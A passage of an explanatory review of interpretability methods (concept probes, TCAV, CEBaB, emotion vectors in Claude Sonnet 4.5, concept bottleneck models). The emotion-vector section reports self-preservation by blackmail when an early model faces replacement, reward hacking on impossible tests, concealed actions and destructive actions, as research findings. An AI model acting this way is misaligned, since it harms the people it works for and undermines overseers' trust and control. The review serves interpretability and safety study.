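The second probe was trained without any images of horses. Across 148 Broden objects, such probes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing gives 50%, so they kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance. The average cosine between the directions of the two kinds of probe was 0.62. For comparison, the cosine between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, was 0.44.

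Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. In their visualisations, the probe for "car" responds to roads and vegetation, and the probe for "building" often responds to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because they show whether sky is present.

The 0.62 probably overstates the problem. The first probe selects the pictures that train the second, so the second partly learns to imitate the first. Some false alarms may also resemble the concept itself, as a cow resembles a horse, rather than sharing only its background. The experiment shows that a CAV can have good accuracy without representing its concept, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical CAV reflects background.

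In the same study, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores were around 70% for dog breeds and mostly close to 50% for other classes, whichever method they used to find the direction. But in several late layers the dog breeds did not stand out. Concepts usually become easier to detect in later layers, so the researchers attribute this to poorly aligned CAVs.

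The difference of means didn't solve the problem. It gave directions very similar to those of the ordinary probes, and the visualisations were typically indistinguishable. This is expected from the example without input B, since a road that appears with most cars is not random noise. Training probes to match the outline of the object worked better. For "car", such a probe responded to shiny metal instead of the road. Giving each unit the same weight at every position also helped. But outlines are expensive to produce, and using them brings back the dependence on datasets like Broden.

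### Probes in language models

Researchers who study language models had already met a related problem with grammar. Suppose a probe reads the activations for each word and predicts its part of speech. It might do well simply by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without detecting the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe in two steps: assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabel the whole text accordingly. "Walk" might become an adjective wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so its selectivity is

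selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. (Selectivity here is unrelated to the class selectivity of units.) Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, which only measure what is there, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople because a probe's results also depend on its own ability to learn the task.

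The check assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a new type of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually encode which word they belong to, so a probe may read the word's identity from them without needing much ability itself. Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous, and Barez and colleagues also treat it as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited.

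Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

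A selective probe can still detect a property that the network never uses. Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on some tasks that required knowing a verb's tense, or whether the subject or object was singular or plural, and on others where these properties were irrelevant. Probes recovered the properties about equally well in both cases, even when the models learned their word representations from scratch, so pretrained representations cannot be the only source of the information.

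In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measure a property's importance by removing it instead of detecting it. They use probes to find the directions that encode a property such as part of speech, remove those directions from BERT's activations, and measure how much worse BERT becomes at predicting words. How well a probe detected a property did not correlate with how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions, so probe accuracy cannot be used to rank concepts by importance.

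Detection and use of a concept can also change differently during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 concepts, including parts of speech and word frequency, through the training of two Pythia models. At each of 19 stages, they measured how well a probe could detect each concept, and how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a control task.

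Probe performance usually rose steadily and then levelled off, while sensitivity often peaked early and fell again, sometimes more than once. Sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. From the 64th training step onward, about 90% of the measurements in the larger model were above the control. Most of these readable concepts therefore lie along directions that matter more than chance would predict, even if probe accuracy doesn't show how much. But this sensitivity is measured along probe directions, so directional divergence could distort it as it distorts TCAV.

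### CEBaB: predicted effects against measured ones

The most direct test of an explanation method is to change a concept in the input and see whether the method predicted the result. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) made this possible for restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote 2,299 real reviews, changing one aspect at a time and keeping everything else the same. For example, they changed "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but kept the rude waiter. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unmentioned. The collection has 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

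Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict each review's star rating, then measured how its output changed between two versions of a review. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. Each explanation method had to estimate the change without seeing the edited review. The errors below are averages, and lower is better.

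| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Repeated removal of probe directions | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Output for another review with the desired ratings | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The direction error is 1 minus the cosine between the predicted and actual changes in BERT's scores for the five possible star ratings. TCAV did no better than random on direction and worse than random on size. Its direction error was also between 1.00 and 1.02 for the three other models Abraham and colleagues tested.

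This is damaging, but the test doesn't suit TCAV well. To get a prediction for each review, Abraham and colleagues had to use TCAV's raw sensitivities instead of its usual score. They also trained the CAV for food to separate reviews that mention the food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. The method therefore can't distinguish an edit that makes the food better from one that makes it worse. The true effects of an edit and its reverse point in opposite directions, so a method that gives the same answer for both averages exactly 1.00 across the two. A CAV trained to separate favourable mentions of the food from unfavourable ones might do better.

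The baseline in the last row finds another real review that a separate classifier estimates to have the desired aspect ratings, and uses BERT's output for that review. It beat most of the dedicated methods. Among those that work on activations, iterative nullspace projection did best on direction. It trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction, and repeats this ten times. After four or five rounds, a new probe does no better than chance. The method doesn't take the direction of the edit as input, but removing "food" from a favourable review and from an unfavourable one can have opposite effects. Its direction error for GPT-2 was 1.00, so its success doesn't extend to every model.

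### Tracing the features behind a probe's score

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal steps that produce a probe's score with those that produce a language model's next token (a word or part of one). Palit and colleagues replace part of the model's calculation with a substitute that expresses it through many learned features, few of which are active at a time. They then trace which active features contribute to the next token's score, as researchers usually do, and also which contribute to the probe's score.

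For each prompt, this gives one set of features behind the probe's score and another behind the next token. Palit and colleagues removed the features that appear in only one set, and separately those that appear in both. The table shows the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the share of next tokens that changed.

| Concept | No removal | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
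|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The reasoning probe gave all the test prompts negative scores, so for that probe, a score closer to zero is a weaker reading. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the probe score by more than half but changed none of the next tokens. Removing the output-only features changed nearly all the tokens and left every probe score almost the same. The pattern was similar in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, except for truthfulness, where the probe was only 55.2% accurate and its score hardly moved.

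The features behind the two scores seem to overlap substantially, although Palit and colleagues describe them as largely non-overlapping. By their own counts, the shared features in Gemma make up about 46% of those behind the probe's score for sentiment, 47% for toxicity, 53% for truthfulness and 60% for reasoning. For truthfulness, they also account for most of the score.

The clean separation in the other two columns is partly a result of the experiment's design. A feature counts as probe-only because the tracing found no substantial contribution to the next token, so removing it should leave that token unchanged. The experiment confirms that the tracing works and shows that a large part of a probe's score can change without affecting the next token, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept. A model processing a harassment report may represent a quoted message as toxic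 and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". Features that have no effect on that word may influence a later sentence.

### What removal and steering can establish

Removing a concept's direction can change the output even if the network doesn't use the concept. In the two-unit example, removing the probe's direction changes input C from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the output from 0 to 0.5. It changes input D from (3, 2) to (2.5, 2.5), which raises the output from 2 to 2.5. Inputs A and B stay the same. The output depends on the concept only after this removal. Removing unit 1, which actually carries the concept, doesn't change the output.

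Steering, which researchers have also tried with emotion-word vectors in a language model, can mislead in the same way. Adding the probe's direction to any of the four inputs lowers the output because the direction includes a negative amount of unit 2. It would be wrong to conclude that the concept itself lowers the output.

Removal can also damage correlated concepts. If the direction for "red" overlaps with the one for "triangle", removing red also removes part of triangle, and a drop in accuracy could be due to either. Abraham and colleagues note that iterative nullspace projection has no control for this. CausaLM, another method in their comparison, controls for it by training a new version of the model to lose one concept while keeping a correlated one. But it can protect only labelled concepts, and it did worse than nullspace projection on BERT, with a direction error of 0.78. Abraham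 and colleagues suspect that methods do better when they work closely with the original model.

Backup copies of a concept can hide its importance when units are removed. Bau and colleagues saw signs of such copies in networks that generate pictures. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" from a generator of church scenes reduced the area covered by trees by only 53.3%. A generator of kitchens had a unit for windows but often drew windows when that unit was inactive. Removing larger groups of units can reveal backups, but it is also more likely to disrupt unrelated functions. Comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random units, as Zhou and colleagues did, at least shows whether the damage is specific to the chosen units.

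Whether a concept seems important also depends on which output is examined. The bed unit seems unimportant if one looks only at overall accuracy, as do the features behind a toxicity probe if one looks only at the next token.

Steering shows what a direction can do when someone sets its value, which may differ from what it does in normal operation. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units in the church generator, doors appeared readily on buildings but rarely in trees or the sky. Testing only the sky would have suggested that the units don't produce doors. Large changes to activations can also create combinations that no real input produces, and the network's response to those may not reflect how it normally works.

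Editing the input avoids most of these difficulties, because the network itself determines how the concept changes the activations. If the output stays the same over many varied edits, the network probably doesn't use the concept for that output, however well a probe detects it. If the output changes, removing candidate units or directions can help locate where the effect arises. The main obstacle is the amount of work. For CEBaB, 254 people wrote and checked edits for four concepts, and Broden has 1,197 concepts. Language models could now write many of the edits, but someone would still have to check that each one changed only the intended concept.

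## Emotion vectors: 171 emotion words looked up in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of its large language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. The researchers took 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and looked for a matching direction for each in the model's activations. They then added some of these directions to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

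### From a word to a vector

Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on another model and described the steps in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

1. Ask Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about a character who feels the emotion, without using the word. With 100 topics, 12 stories per topic and 171 emotions, that makes 205,200 stories.
2. Run the stories through the model and record the activations of a layer about two thirds of the way through. Average them over each story from the 50th token onward, when the emotion should be apparent.
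3. Average the results for each emotion and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and find the main directions along which their activations vary, enough to cover half of the variance. Remove these directions from every emotion vector.

A CAV comes from a classifier that separates a concept's examples from other examples, whereas an emotion vector is the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other emotions on the list.

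That contrast makes every vector depend on the whole list. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the stories average (5, 1) for "happy", (1, 1) for "sad" and (3, 4) for "afraid". The overall average is (3, 2), and subtracting it gives a "happy" vector of (2, −1). Without "afraid" on the list, the overall average would be (3, 1) and the "happy" vector (2, 0), so the −1 reflects only the contrast with "afraid".

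The last step removes only what varies in the neutral dialogues. Mentions of a pounding heart are common in stories about fear but presumably rare in requests for help with a spreadsheet, so the "afraid" vector probably still reflects them.

### What the list decides in advance

This procedure cannot find a state that has no emotion word. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes the vectors as a projection of a richer space onto 171 axes that people chose, which misses anything perpendicular to all of them. The model Hollowell used has 4,608 activations per token in each layer, so the 171 vectors leave more than 4,400 dimensions unmeasured. Most of those presumably have nothing to do with emotion, but the method cannot identify the ones that do.

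The list also contains many near-synonyms. In Hollowell's replication, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.987. The top passages of sixteen vectors for kinds of fear filled 320 places but contained only 72 distinct peaks. Hollowell concludes that on natural text, the fear family behaves like a single detector of racing hearts. Having 171 names therefore doesn't mean that the model distinguishes 171 states.

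Sonnet 4.5 wrote the examples itself, so each vector reflects what the model writes when asked for that emotion. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge, in a passage Hollowell quotes, that such vectors "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". They also say they cannot be certain the vectors capture "all or only the emotion concepts we intend". Emotions might be stored in combinations of directions, or in parts of the model that the method doesn't read.

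### Detection on other text

To check that the vectors weren't specific to the stories, the researchers measured their activity on a large collection of other documents. Anthropic reports that each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Another test varied only the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

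The Tylenol result is good evidence that the vector responds to meaning and not just to emotional vocabulary. It also makes the label "afraid" harder to interpret. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a LessWrong essay, points out that the user in one version of this test claims to feel great. The "afraid" vector can't be tracking the user's stated mood in that version, and the essay suggests that it may be involved in assessing risk.

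Hollowell found that for 90 of the 171 vectors, the most activating token in 47,274 documents was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, 66.0% of the time against 51.5% for the emotion vectors, so part of the problem comes from looking at extreme values. Across all the vectors' top 20 documents, 148 contained the emotion word, but the peak fell on that word in only nine. The surrounding passages usually did fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at locating the emotion within them.

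Anthropic describes the emotion vectors as "local", meaning that they track the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text rather than a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story, they temporarily follow the character's emotions. The researchers also tried to train a probe for a character's lasting emotional state, but the passages that activated it most strongly showed little emotional content, which they attributed to overfitting.

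### The geometry of the vectors

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the emotion vectors varied most. The first component accounted for about 27% of the variance and the second for about 14%. For 45 emotions that people had rated in a 1977 study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

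Much of this resemblance to human psychology comes from the vocabulary of the stories, so it is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem. When Hollowell repeated the analysis using only Gemma's embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them, the correlation with valence was already 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the main layer. The correlation with arousal rose more, from 0.18 to 0.67, so the layers do seem to build that part of the structure.

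### Steering preferences, blackmail and cheating

Another detection result is that emotion vectors predict which tasks the model prefers. The researchers listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between pairs of them. They used these choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (*r* = 0.71).

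To test for causal influence, the researchers added emotion vectors to the activations while the model read some of the activities. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, gives the results alongside a replication. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, a gain of that size would turn an even choice into one where the model picks the steered activity 77% of the time. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted preferences beforehand, so the vectors influenced preferences much as their earlier correlations suggested.

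The blackmail test cast the model as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read other people's desperate emails, and rose sharply when it reasoned about its own deadline and chose blackmail. These activations show only a correlation, but adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it, which is evidence of a causal effect.

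Other vectors had less obvious effects. Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

The researchers found the same pattern for reward hacking, which means passing a test by a trick instead of doing the task. In one task, the model had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and fell once a trick had passed the tests. Adding the "calm" vector made cheating rarer, while subtracting it or adding "desperate" increased cheating equally. The model had outbursts in capital letters when "calm" was subtracted, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical when "desperate" was added.

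### Is "desperate" the right name?

Peiris argues that the vectors may reflect the kind of situation the model represents itself as being in, such as having few options left or being watched, rather than an emotion. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly pick them up. On this view, the activation of the "desperate" vector falls after a successful trick because a way out has appeared, which doesn't require any emotion.

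Some of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, steering with either "paranoia", an emotional state, or "perfectionist", a personality trait, made the model more careful about destructive actions. Positive emotion vectors made such actions more common, whereas in the cheating tests a negative emotion preceded misconduct. A shift between cautious and decisive situations would explain both results. But different emotions also affect people differently, so the contrast between the two tests is not strong evidence against the emotional reading.

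Peiris also objects that if desperation drives the cheating, adding the "desperate" vector should produce visibly desperate text. This objection is weak, because a representation can affect a decision without affecting the tone of the text. The steering results show that the direction affects cheating under either interpretation, but they don't establish whether its emotional component causes the effect.

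Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed its actions. Anthropic had studied these episodes using features from a learned dictionary but had not reported emotion vectors for them. If those features were strongly active while the emotion vectors barely changed, the 171 words would miss the relevant structure. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" may be an example, since its published cosine with its nearest emotion vectors was only about 0.13. A single vector with that cosine accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, though several vectors together could account for more.

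Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human emotions and are driven by these representations. It adds that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". It defends the vocabulary on the grounds that calling the model "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with measurable effects. This justifies using the word for the pattern, but the word also leads readers to expect other similarities to human desperation, which need their own tests.

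### Replications on open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, so they repeated the study on models with public weights. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two small models and two sets of stories, one written by each model. The table gives the best layer for each correlation.

| Model | Source of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
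|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

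Valence appears every time, but whether arousal does depends on who wrote the examples and how many emotions are on the list. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation with arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated. In *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, the second axis separated stubborn and vindictive states from serene and nostalgic ones, which isn't quite arousal.

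Steering has replicated less well. In Hong's test on Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors matched the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios, and 139 of the 171 correlated with preferences above 0.3 in absolute value. But steering had the opposite effect from that in Claude. Vectors associated with liked activities lowered the scores of the steered activities, with a correlation of −0.962. Hong suggests that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly.

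The correlation was high, but the changes were small. Steering with "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, so an option that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 49% of the time. Hong steered at a single layer, while Anthropic may have used several. This could explain part of the difference in effect size, but it doesn't obviously explain the reversed sign.

*Gemotions* also repeated the blackmail test, with 100 trials per condition. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. Adding "desperate" or "calm" moved the rate in the same direction as in Anthropic's study. But with so few trials, even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, could plausibly be due to chance, and a starting rate of 86% leaves little room for an increase.

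A stricter test compares emotion directions with random ones. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models from human-labelled comments. Probes that used only the activations along these eight vectors told positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. They then removed the emotion directions and asked the models to classify the tweets. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions with a similar total effect on the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and not statistically significant.

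These models are far smaller than Claude, and judging a tweet is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a specifically emotional mechanism, since the emotion directions may share general information about sentiment with many other directions.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S6, the full text of Anthropic's study, because the researcher noted that a tool refused another copy of it as "not to be used" and asked for a check that I could not make. I relied on Anthropic's summary and the other pages, so the section lacks Claude's exact blackmail and reward-hacking rates under steering. I can add them if you clear S6.

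## Concept bottleneck models: predicting birds and knee arthritis through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has named concepts built in during training, so researchers don't have to search for them afterward. Anthropic did have to search a finished model for its emotion vectors, and critics still dispute their names. Koh and colleagues built CBMs to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify bird species in photographs.

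### Three ways to train a bottleneck

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor *g* turns an input *x* into *k* values, one per concept, and the label predictor *f* turns those values into an answer, *f*(*g*(*x*)). Each training example comes with true concept values *c* and a correct answer *y*. Let *C* be the concept loss, which grows as the predicted concept values move away from *c*, and *T* the task loss, which does the same for the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes:

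- **Independent:** fit *g* by minimising *C*(*g*(*x*), *c*), and separately fit *f* on the true concept values by minimising *T*(*f*(*c*), *y*).
- **Sequential:** fit *g* in the same way, then freeze it and fit *f* on its predictions by minimising *T*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).
- **Joint:** fit both parts at once by minimising *T*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* *C*(*g*(*x*), *c*).

Independent training does not expose *f* to *g*'s mistakes. Sequential training lets *f* adapt to them, and joint training also lets the concept values shift if that improves the answer. The number *λ* limits this shift. As *λ* approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and a very large *λ* gives much the same result as sequential training.

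### How Koh and colleagues made the two lists

The knee data cover 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Radiologists graded the arthritis from 0 to 4 and also looked for 18 specific findings. They recorded most of these findings only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee, so Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero. The findings then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades. They also dropped eight findings, such as cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten were bone spurs in four places, hardened bone in four and a narrowed joint space in two.

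The bird photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species with 312 yes-or-no attributes. A single non-expert crowdworker annotated each picture, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled such disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

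Voting removes noise, but the labels then describe the species rather than the photograph, so a bird seen from behind is still labeled as having a striped breast if its species has one. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the voted labels match the original annotations on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Counting only the annotations that crowdworkers were sure of raises the figure to just 84%.

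### Errors compared with an ordinary network

| Model | Knee grade error (scale 0–3) | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

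The knee errors are root mean square errors. On knees, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and a sequential CBM trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. On birds, the ordinary network made fewer mistakes than any CBM. The network in the last row, which learned the concepts as a side task but did not have to pass everything through them, had the lowest bird error of all. This suggests that learning the attributes improved accuracy and that the CBMs did worse because they relied on the attributes alone.

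Probes recovered the concepts from the ordinary network less accurately than the CBMs predicted them, so Koh and colleagues advise training on the concepts directly if they are known in advance. However, the 3% error on bird concepts is measured against the voted labels, and a predictor that reported exactly what each annotator saw would disagree with those labels on about 18% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a much lower error is possible only if the model predicts what is typical of the species, including parts that the photograph does not show.

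In one test, the bottleneck made the model more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, and the joint CBM 48.2%. Many species share each attribute, so no attribute appeared against only one kind of background. The researchers don't expect every list of concepts to have this effect.

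### Correcting a concept value

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one supplied by a person. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes a small CBM that tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using six concepts, with values from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). The label predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products to get *s*. The probability of a Savannah sparrow is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The example below works through an intervention on this model, using three of the concepts and invented numbers.

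| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Product | Product after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| White throat | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| **Sum *s*** | | | **−0.8** | **2.0** |
| **Probability of Savannah** | | | **31%** | **88%** |

The model has missed the stripes and predicts "Le Conte's". A user who sees them sets the first value to 1. The sum rises by the weight times the change, 2.0 × 1.4 = 2.8, and the prediction changes. Correcting a concept whose weight is close to zero would hardly affect the prediction, however wrong the concept's value was.

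Koh and colleagues simulated interventions with a program that replaced predicted concept values with the dataset's labels, rather than testing them with people. For knees, the program corrected the most useful concept first, and correcting just two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, it corrected groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, in random order. Accuracy improved substantially only after it had corrected several groups.

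Independent CBMs benefited most from corrections, presumably because their label predictors had learned from true concept values. In a joint knee model with *λ* at only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's concept values no longer matched their names closely enough. On the knee data, corrections also helped a linear label predictor less than a small non-linear one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

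The knee result is more convincing than the bird result because a radiologist had recorded the values for that particular knee. The bird corrections use values voted for the whole species, so each correction in effect reveals part of the right answer. Saralajew and colleagues note that every species has its own combination of the 112 voted values, so enough corrections identify the species. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic, although they did set attributes of hidden body parts to "absent".

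Real helpers also make mistakes. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, simulated this with pictures of two types of fictional robot, whose body parts differ according to a rule the researchers wrote. A CBM with the right list of concepts was 84.5% accurate, and correcting every concept perfectly raised this to 92.0%. A simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept raised accuracy only to 86.0%, while a language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered it to 83.6%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

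### The accuracy ceiling

If two classes have the same values for every listed concept, a label predictor that sees only those values cannot tell them apart. Its best strategy is to guess the most common class for each combination of values, which gives

best accuracy = Σ꜀ max_y *P*(*c*, *y*)

where *P*(*c*, *y*) is the share of examples with concept values *c* and class *y*. Suppose a list contains only body colour and beak colour, and the photographs show 60 crows, 40 ravens and 100 gulls. Crows and ravens are both black with black beaks, so the best guess for them is "crow", and the ceiling is (60 + 100) / 200 = 80%. Now add "large" to the list, and suppose that it applies to 35 of the ravens and 5 of the crows. The best guesses are then right for 35 large black birds, 55 smaller ones and 100 gulls, and the ceiling rises to 95%.

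For example, Koh and colleagues changed the task by merging knee grades 0 and 1, because their concept list could not separate them.

Counting combinations doesn't work for long lists of concepts, because 112 attributes allow so many combinations that most occur only once. Researchers instead train a classifier on the true concept values and test it on new examples. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) extends this to incomplete sets of corrections. During training, each concept value has a 25% chance of being replaced by 0.5, meaning "unknown", so a single classifier can estimate the best accuracy for any subset of concepts.

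When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on CUB's original annotations, the best one identified 37.5% of birds. They treat this as a rough guide to the highest possible accuracy, not a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and yes-or-no labels don't record how strong the evidence is. With the voted labels, each species has a unique combination, so a classifier could reach 100%, even though voting adds no information about what a photograph shows.

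*Concept frustration* (2026) derives the best possible accuracy for a simplified case, in which the concepts follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of them is positive. If the listed concepts account for a share *R*² of the variance of that sum, the best accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(*R*)/π. A list that accounts for half of the variance allows 75% accuracy, and one that accounts for 90% allows about 90%. An unlisted concept does less harm if it correlates with listed ones, because they account for part of its effect.

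The robot experiment shows how a gap in the concept list limits corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept "foot shape" with six specific kinds of foot, as an annotator who had seen only those six might do, but 40% of the test robots had other kinds. With every concept perfectly corrected, the CBM was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was still about two points below the 88% of an ordinary network.

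Concept leakage, or hidden information in the concept values, can raise a CBM's accuracy above the ceiling. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that when the concept list is incomplete, leakage keeps accuracy up at low *λ*, and accuracy falls at high *λ*.

### Lists written by language models

Most datasets have no concept labels, so newer methods get both the list and the labels from other models. A label-free CBM, for instance, works as follows:

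1. Ask a language model which visible features help to recognise each class, and filter the answers.
2. Use CLIP to score how well each phrase fits each training image.
3. Train a linear layer on top of an image network to reproduce these scores.
4. Train a linear label predictor on the result, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

LaBo, a related method, skips the third step and feeds CLIP's scores directly to the label predictor. VLG-CBM gets yes-or-no concept labels by replacing CLIP with Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes.

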